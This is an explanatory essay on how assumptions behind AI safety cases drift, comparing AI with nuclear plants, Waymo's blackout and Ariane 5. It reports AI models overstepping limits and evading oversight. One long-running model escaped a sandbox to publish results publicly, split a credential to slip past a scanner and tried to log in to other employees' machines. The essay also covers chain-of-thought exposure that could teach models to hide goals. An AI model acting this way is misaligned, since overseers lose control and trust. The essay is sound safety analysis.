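| Install a new model but keep the old instructions and alert thresholds | The new model does better work | A monitor calibrated to the model it watches | Date of the last calibration, compared with the model's |

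Suppose, for illustration, that four safeguards each miss one harmful change in 10, independently. One harmful change in 10,000 then gets past all four. If each safeguard weakens until it misses one in four, one in 256 gets through, about 39 times as many. A manager who checked any one safeguard would see that it still caught most harmful changes. In practice, even more would probably get through, because safeguards that people have relaxed for the same reason tend to miss the same things.

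Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower kind of drift, in which agents write more and more of the code, tests and documentation that reviewers use to decide what is normal. An agent's systematic mistakes can then end up in the tests meant to catch them. Even a careful reviewer may go wrong by reading the agent's explanation first and then looking for code that matches it.

The STPA analysis adds ways a correction can fail. For example, an engineer might tighten an agent's permissions and see the new setting on the screen while the agent keeps its old access through a stored credential. Reading the official policy would not reveal the problem, so the company would have to test what the agent can actually reach.

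### Authority to expand without authority to contract

Someone has to notice drift from the approved assumptions and have the power to reverse it. Carlucci and colleagues described the developer's published arrangements as 21 relationships between a controller and what it controls, and used STECA to find about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in them. The public documents describe monitoring, access controls and code review in some detail, but contain much less about who keeps the rules behind those safeguards up to date.

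Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

If nobody maintains the access policy, code reviewers can approve 200 changes, each on its merits, without anyone checking their combined effect on the system.

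The documents name an executive who can let staff use a model before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody with matching authority to narrow a deployment again. This slightly overstates the case, because their own table lets the same executive "authorise or restrict" deployment scope when deciding whether to scale up. The public record still does not show who would restrict a model already in use if its safeguards weakened, which is an important gap. An engineer who thinks an agent has too much access may therefore not know whom to ask.

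Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents and no operational data, so they analysed how the work is supposed to be done, although FRAM is meant for studying how people actually do it. They found plausible routes to drift, but can't say whether any company has taken one. Where the public documents name nobody for a job, someone inside the company may still be responsible for it. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and acknowledge that other analysts would have produced a different list. Using FRAM also means assuming that nobody is working against the controls, so an agent that deliberately looked for the weakest control would be a separate and more serious problem.

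They want regulators to consider requiring developers to disclose operating figures regularly, publishing summaries and giving an auditor the full data in confidence. An auditor with a year of figures on exceptions and reviewer workload could see drift that would not appear in any framework document.

### A model that keeps trying

A new model can invalidate an assumption even when the safeguards haven't changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. When a sandbox blocked it, the model often looked for a way around the block, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

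In one test, the model tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task taken from a public contest. It was instructed to post its results only to OpenAI's Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

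The sandbox had contained earlier models partly because they stopped after a few attempts. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of finding a way out (an invented figure). A model that stops after three attempts gets out about 3% of the time, and one that makes 200 attempts gets out about 87% of the time. An engineer who had watched the sandbox contain earlier models for a year could easily have mistaken their lack of persistence for the sandbox's reliability.

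Another case convinced OpenAI that it had to monitor differently. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them while the program was running, so the credential never appeared whole in the scanned code. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

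A monitor that checks one action at a time can approve every step of such a sequence, because each step, such as storing a piece of text or joining two pieces together, is harmless on its own. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, meaning all the actions so far, for signs that the model is working around a restriction.

OpenAI suspended access to the model while it did this. It also turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, something its models had done less well as runs got longer. Then it replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and notes that a model may not misbehave in the same way when staff replay a situation.

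"Low severity" also covers a wide range of behavior. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines for no good reason, and failed. If a safety case assumed that an agent stays on its own user's machines, the attempt violated that assumption, however little damage it did.

On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored limited access to one model. The same day, it connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Both statements can be true, because the report covered only limited internal use of that model and the break-in happened during a research evaluation. But a reader who took the report to cover OpenAI's agents in general would have been wrong.

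Two measurements from the session logs could have shown the change earlier. One is the number of times a model tries again after a safeguard blocks it, which would have jumped as soon as staff started using the new model. The other is the ratio of the longest run in use to the longest run in testing. If the tests last an hour and staff leave the model running for two days, the assumption that tests resemble use no longer holds, whatever the test scores are.

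According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review that takes place before it uses a new model more widely as an agent inside the company. The review should catch a model that is plainly worse than its predecessor, but it is less likely to catch behaviour that appears only on the second day of a task.

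### Reasoning that graders were not meant to see

OpenAI treats monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, as one of several layers of defence for its agents. This monitoring depends on the company's rule that automated graders must not see the reasoning during training.

In some of the reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI broke its own rule against giving graders access to the chain of thought. It discovered this only after it built software to detect such exposure and scanned its past training runs. It then investigated the effects and concluded that the models' reasoning was probably about as useful to monitors as before.

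OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an outside group, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. OpenAI also tested the trained models and found no large loss of monitorability.

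Redwood Research accepts that this rules out a large effect, but argues that a small one could hide in the noise. Graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison could miss a case where seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. To see how much training that could involve, it assumed that the run used 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and that up to 1.5% of the training was affected:

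10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1,500,000,000 tokens

That may be more than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly such training spoils a model's reasoning. In OpenAI's own experiments, all but one of which had more affected samples than any released model, the training did not change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties but is less sure about rare ones, such as whether a model would occasionally have mentioned a goal its developers would not want it to have.

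Redwood Research writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about these models. It estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the training taught them to keep quiet about worrying goals. It expects that the models' reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, so the more likely loss is of early evidence that something is wrong with a model. Outsiders cannot make a firmer estimate because the amount of reinforcement learning OpenAI uses is a commercial secret.

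Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects similar errors that Anthropic has disclosed. A technical fault let graders see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier fault had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent it.

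Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers exposed reasoning and an instance in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

Inspecting 100 random episodes would almost certainly have caught the larger fault. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. Redwood Research guesses that the inspection would have taken a few hours, provided the inspector knew what to look for. The same sample would miss the smaller fault 99% of the time. To catch that fault, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that alters only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the score changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would take one person a couple of weeks, though it admits to speculating about how Anthropic operates.

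Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning to argue that its models were safe, and Redwood Research thinks the company takes more care over the central parts of its case. That is a fair defence of the individual decision, but problems arise when a later safety case relies on a property that nobody was protecting at the time. Developers also train new models partly on the output of old ones, so the effect could pass to a model whose own training followed the rules.

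The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its graders away from the reasoning, but OpenAI's scan later showed that it had not. Redwood Research had no way to know this, and OpenAI did not know until it built the detector.

Mistaken descriptions of safeguards can cause the same problem. In April 2026, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic amended a passage on its monitoring system to clarify that red-teamers had attacked only one key component. Anyone who had planned around the original wording would have believed that red-teamers had tested the whole system.

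### A power cut in San Francisco

Growth can make an assumption false even when the software and procedures stay the same. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also waits for a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages. The checks depend on having enough assistants to answer every car promptly.

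On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The table combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and for some hours the cars have no notable trouble | Waymo |
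| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo in the way and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power | Waymo |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| After 17:14 | A stalled Waymo blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
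| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars | SFMTA |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of the cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. Waymo notes that ordinary traffic caused some of these stops, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

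Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A team of assistants can cope all afternoon and then fail within minutes if requests start arriving faster than it can answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 assistants are free and each check takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars wait briefly. At 50, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting and a car joining the queue will wait about five minutes. The average response time gives little warning, because it stays low until demand passes 40 requests a minute.

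Cars waiting in the queue also add to it by blocking other cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis blocked others during the outage, and that clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. Assistants who deal with each car separately can't easily see which cars to move first.

The company's emergency line had the same weakness. The city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times that day and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA says a similar problem occurred on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response and the mayor had to send a text message. Hold times on the emergency line were therefore evidence, six months before the blackout, that Waymo could be short of staff when the city needed them.

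Since the outage, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. This alert would probably have gone off at around 17:00, up to 55 minutes before the company suspended service. If Waymo had counted the dark signals its cars were meeting, it could have had a warning hours earlier, while the assistants were still keeping up. The best long-term measure would be the number of cars per assistant, which Waymo could compare with the number its staff can handle when many cars request help at once. SFCTA reports that the company declined to give city supervisors that ratio.

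Waymo can now also mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This addresses surges caused by power cuts, but not other surges. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in traffic after crowds gathered to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several ran out of battery. In a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), the mayor wrote that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". Waymo replied that it had served other large events successfully. By then its fleet had grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur.

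SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's fleet and are updated when the fleet or service area grows. Growth would then trigger a review, much as a new valve does at a nuclear plant. Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the new rules needed to address. It also opposed a proposal that companies file a new 30-day attestation when they change their operating conditions in ways that materially affect passenger safety plans. That objection is reasonable, because regulators introduced the attestation to make sure that new companies had some experience on the road. But a new attestation requirement would not have caught this problem, because a company can double its fleet on the same streets without changing its declared operating conditions.

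## How software-defined systems differ from physical plants

Engineers developed operating limits and change control for machinery that stays in one place, changes slowly and obeys known physical laws. AI systems differ on all three points. A software service, for example, can double in size under the same licence, which a power station can't do. Some of these differences make safety-case assumptions harder to keep true, but a few make this much easier.

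### Changes nobody sees

One person can change an AI system in a minute. To move a valve at a nuclear plant, by contrast, somebody has to order parts, arrange the work and turn up with tools, so colleagues have days to notice the change even if the paperwork goes wrong.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions to a model. Grok began inserting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about unrelated subjects, such as business software. xAI, quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat, said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompts. Nothing in that explanation suggests that the model itself had changed, so testing the model without the new prompt would probably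 have found nothing wrong.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). If that explanation was right, the company had known for three months that somebody could change the prompt without approval.

Software can be changed quickly, which makes assumptions harder to maintain, but it also allows stricter change control. A server can reject any prompt change that a second person hasn't approved, whereas a written rule can't physically stop a fitter from altering equipment. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It did not explain how the change got past the existing review, so outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would have stopped it.

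The company also began publishing Grok's prompts, so anyone can compare two versions line by line. Publishing them doesn't prove that the live prompt matches the published one, though software could compare them every minute. People may also see a change without understanding its effects. Newsday reports that one of the published instructions was to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. Nobody can calculate from that sentence how Grok will answer a question about vaccines, whereas an engineer can calculate how a wider pipe changes the flow of water.

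### One name, several systems

A nuclear plant's operating limits apply to particular equipment on a particular site, but a single AI model's name can cover systems running on different hardware. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and aims for the same quality on all three. Three faults overlapped in August and September 2025.

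| Fault | Cause | Extent | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August, routing software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected the routing on 4 September, with the last platform following by 18 September |
| Stray text in answers | A wrong setting on servers with Google chips, from 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days, Sonnet 4 for about eight | Reversed the change on 2 September |
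| The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared | New code exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed the change from 4 September and adopted a more exact method |

The routing fault affected fewer than four in a million Sonnet 4 requests on Google's cloud service and at most 1,800 in a million on Amazon's. A customer who tested the model on one platform would have learned little about how it was working on another.

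A small share of requests can also affect many people. If 0.8% of messages go to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Anthropic reports that roughly 30% of people using its coding tool, Claude Code, had at least one misrouted message. Some had many more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

Anthropic normally tests a change on benchmarks and releases it to a small group first. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Random variation would have made it hard to see anyway. On a 500-question test where the model usually answers 80% correctly, its score will typically vary by nearly two percentage points by chance, so a fault that spoils 0.8% of the answers won't stand out.

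These faults reduced the quality of answers, and Anthropic reports no effect on safety. But a model used as a safety monitor could deteriorate in the same way, and its old test results would still list the correct model name. A safety case for an AI system therefore has to identify the chips, server settings and supporting software as well as the model. It is then harder to ensure that the system in service is the one that was tested, because many more parts can change separately.

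### Copies that fail together

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded less than a minute into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

The Ariane 5 rocket carried two units that measured its position and movement, one active and one on standby. Both had the same hardware and software. Each unit converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The standby unit stopped, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

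A plant's two diesel generators usually fail independently, so if each fails to start once in 100 attempts, both fail about once in 10,000. Two copies of a program fail together when both receive an input that the program handles wrongly, so if such an input arises once in 100 flights, the chance of losing both is still one in 100. Plants have shared faults too, such as contaminated fuel, but engineers should expect them in software. The same problem arises when a developer has one copy of a model check another's work, and a jailbreak that works in one conversation may work in millions of others.

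Software-defined systems are easier to fix once someone finds a fault. A company can correct every copy on its own servers within days, whereas the maker of a defective diesel part has to visit every plant that uses it.

Shared faults also affect the choice of safe state. The Ariane specification required each unit to shut down after any software error, which made sense if a random hardware fault had damaged one unit and the other still worked. On this flight, both units shut down although their hardware was working. The Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead. If an AI company automatically switched off any monitor that returned an error, one bug could disable all its monitors.

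### Margins and cliffs

The Ariane engineers had foreseen this kind of error. They found seven variables that could grow too large and added protection for four of them. Protecting the other three would have saved the rocket, but the engineers left them unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small, and because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity.

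The engineers' reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, but they didn't record it in the source code. Several project partners had agreed to the assumption, but the Inquiry Board concluded that the volume of other documents had in effect hidden it from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. The routine that failed did nothing useful after lift-off. On earlier rockets, it let controllers restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. The Board presumed that engineers kept the routine on Ariane 5 because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

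A steel pipe usually has some strength in reserve, and it may bulge or leak before it bursts. The number conversion in Ariane's software worked at 32,767 and stopped the computer at 32,768. Years of successful Ariane 4 flights could not reveal this limit because the value never came near it.

Some assumptions about AI have a margin that staff can watch, such as the time a red team needs to get past a developer's safeguards. Others have no such margin. A sandbox either has a route to the internet or it doesn't, and staff get no early reading to act on before somebody discovers the route. This makes such assumptions harder to keep true in software than in a plant.

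### A component that looks for the gap

According to the Inquiry Board, the Ariane programme had prepared mainly for random hardware failures. A design error destroyed the rocket instead, and would have done so on every flight along the same path. An AI agent can create a further problem by searching for design errors, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.

Suppose a system has 1,000 possible settings and one of them is unsafe. An operator who slips and picks a setting at random has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing it. An agent that tries a different setting every second will find it within 17 minutes. We can therefore use the rarity of the flaw to estimate the operator's risk, but not the agent's.

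Power stations have to guard against human saboteurs, but not against components that try to get around their own controls, as an AI system may. Past performance is also a weaker guide when a component can change tactics. OpenAI found that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured the failures it saw in internal use of its long-running model.

This difference makes almost every assumption harder to keep true. The only advantage is that developers can use the same ability themselves, as OpenAI does when it has models attack its sandboxes.

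### Records, rollback and replay

Software preserves evidence much better than machinery does. The Ariane investigators had to recover the failed units from about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna, because the rocket could transmit failure details only for whichever unit stopped first. An AI developer's servers can record every action an agent takes and store the record elsewhere.

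Two things limit this advantage. First, an agent may be able to edit its own record, which is why OpenAI has recommended write-once storage for transcripts, according to The Indian Express. Second, privacy is a reason not to let engineers read everything. Anthropic's privacy controls restricted access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected those users but made the faults of 2025 harder to find.

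Replay means running the same software on the same inputs to see whether it fails again. After the Ariane accident, investigators fed data from the flight into the software of the rocket's inertial reference units and reproduced the whole chain of events. The Inquiry Board concluded that a similar test before launch, with simulated signals, would have exposed the fault. The project team had planned to include the real units in its simulations but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified.

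Failures in large AI models are harder to reproduce. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Such a reversal, or rollback, restores an earlier version and so gives software a safe state that no plant has, since nobody can return a corroded pipe to its earlier condition. Anthropic removed the stray text this way. However, a company can only roll back once it knows which change to suspect, and Anthropic at first did not connect a surge in complaints on 29 August with a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers.

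The compiler bug shows that a system can also depend on a safeguard in ways nobody knows about. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related fault. They removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. The workaround had protected Claude from that bug for eight months, but no list of assumptions could have included this because nobody knew the bug existed. This is a practical reason to remove old safeguards one at a time and watch what happens, even when they no longer seem necessary.

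### An assumption as a release check

A release check is an automatic test that a new version must pass before it goes into service. The Ariane Inquiry Board wanted engineers to identify the implicit assumptions their code made about incoming values and to compare them with the restrictions on each piece of equipment. For the variable that failed, a check could be a single line:

largest value predicted while the routine runs ≤ 32,767

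The check would pass with Ariane 4's flight path but fail with Ariane 5's, alerting the engineers months before launch. However, the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. If somebody had written the check and run it on Ariane 4's data, it would have passed and made everyone more confident in a mistake.

The company with the database agent could check its assumption about the gateway like this:

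```
Block the release if any of these is true:
- the agent has a database login that bypasses the gateway
- a harmless test command runs before its 15 minutes are up
- the monitor has no record of the test command
- the list of logins is more than one hour old
```

This is easier than anything a physical plant can do. The check takes almost no effort, runs the same way at any hour, and can stop a release without anyone arguing with a manager. The last line is needed because the first test would pass even if the list were outdated.

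The check still covers only changes that go through the release process. The colleague who gave the agent a second login did not release anything, so the check would not have run. The company should therefore repeat it whenever a login changes and at regular intervals. Even then, the check doesn't show whether the person on call will wake up, or whether the monitor would detect a destructive command very unlike the test command. A capable agent might also recognise the test command and behave well until the test was over.

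After its faults, Anthropic added a check of this kind that tests for unexpected characters. It can easily spot a Thai word in an English answer, but it would miss the obvious syntax errors that the same fault produced in code, which would contain only ordinary characters. A misrouted request need not produce any strange characters either. The company has also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which should catch more.

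Too many checks can also cause trouble. If a release has to pass 50 independent checks and each one wrongly fails 1% of the time, about 40% of sound releases will fail at least one. Engineers will get used to rerunning the checks. But if a release has an intermittent fault that shows up in half of all runs, it has a seven in eight chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A company that permits reruns should keep the failed results and require someone to explain them.

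### Models that learn while in use

A release check depends on there being a distinct release, which today's large language models mostly have because developers fix a model's weights before deployment and change them only in a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models updated their weights continuously as people used them.

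Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware when testers ask. Once the assistant is in use, security professionals sometimes object to its refusals, most with a legitimate reason. The assistant learns that agreeing usually satisfies people, and it gradually refuses less. Nobody has attacked it or approved a change, but after six months the test results no longer describe how it behaves.

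One possible answer is a drift bound, which triggers a new evaluation when the model has moved too far from the version that testers approved. The starting point for the measurement matters. Suppose the assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests at first and loses a tenth of a percentage point each day. A rule that allows a change of half a point a day will never trigger, even though the refusal rate will fall to 80% after 180 days. A rule that allows a change of two points from the original figure will trigger in about three weeks.

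More frequent testing is not a complete answer, because the model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Rollback is also less useful, because restoring earlier weights discards everything useful the model has learned since. Nobody yet knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson and keep the rest. By contrast, if a model with fixed weights looks up a harmful document, staff can delete the document.

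A reactor also changes in service, because radiation makes its steel more brittle, but engineers know the direction of that change and can test samples of the metal. With a model that keeps learning, they would have to discover both the direction and the speed of the change. The essay suggests logging what a model learns and keeping the parts that govern safety separate from the parts that change, but describes none of its proposals as fully developed. It also says that continual learning has not yet arrived at scale for frontier models and will probably take a while.

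### Whether the methods transfer

Safety-case professionals and AI developers disagree about how far this difference excuses departures from established practice. Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the practice. These researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues point out that this justification fails unless the researchers also adopt those industries' methods.

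They contrast the focus on release with aerospace practice, where an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because test flights didn't crash. They say a frontier safety case tends to rest on the developer's failure to find anything wrong with the finished model. Habli and colleagues add that such arguments usually concern a model's capabilities apart from any particular setting, which helps explain why conditions of use get so little attention.

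OpenAI, which still only aspires to safety cases, doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, citing the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An engine designer can predict roughly how a thicker blade will behave, but a model developer chooses data and rewards and then has to test the model to find out what it does. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to struggle with AI.

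The difficulty of predicting a model's behaviour affects some parts of a safety case much more than others. A developer can keep a log of hazards, name a person who accepts each remaining risk, and review a new login without predicting what the model will do. The developer can fairly say that it can't calculate the chance of a catastrophe the way a nuclear engineer calculates the chance of losing power, but that doesn't justify leaving an assumption without an owner.

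Some critics doubt that safety cases work well even in the industries that invented them. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), her criticisms echo the official review of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The review called the aircraft's safety case essentially a "paperwork" exercise that had missed the key dangers.

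*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* accepts the point about bias but replies that British and Australian regulators deal with it by challenging each safety case rigorously. It also disputes Leveson's claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, because she gives no source and the published North Sea figures don't support it. Wilkinson helped design these regulatory systems, so he is hardly neutral. But he and Leveson agree that there are few rigorous studies either way.

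Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also take the risk of confirmation bias seriously, but they reject other objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. Feakins and colleagues say something close to this happens with frontier AI, so the objection may apply to AI developers even though it is unfair to the nuclear industry. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further on bias, reporting research that suggests a safety case free of it may be impossible to produce.

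Wilkinson's defence is also weaker for AI, because it depends on a strong regulator. No regulator yet licenses AI models based on a safety case, the way ONR licenses nuclear sites. OpenAI's proposed dissent report is only a partial substitute, because a colleague at the same company writes it.

In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) favored required processes, arguing that following one is not subject to confirmation bias because nobody selects which evidence to show the regulator. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it.

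An automatic release check is about as close as software gets to the process Leveson describes, because its result doesn't depend on how much the team wants to launch. But people still choose what it tests and which data it uses, and the Ariane partners chose to leave out the flight path. The Inquiry Board therefore asked for outsiders in future reviews to examine the substance of each argument instead of confirming that the checks had been done.
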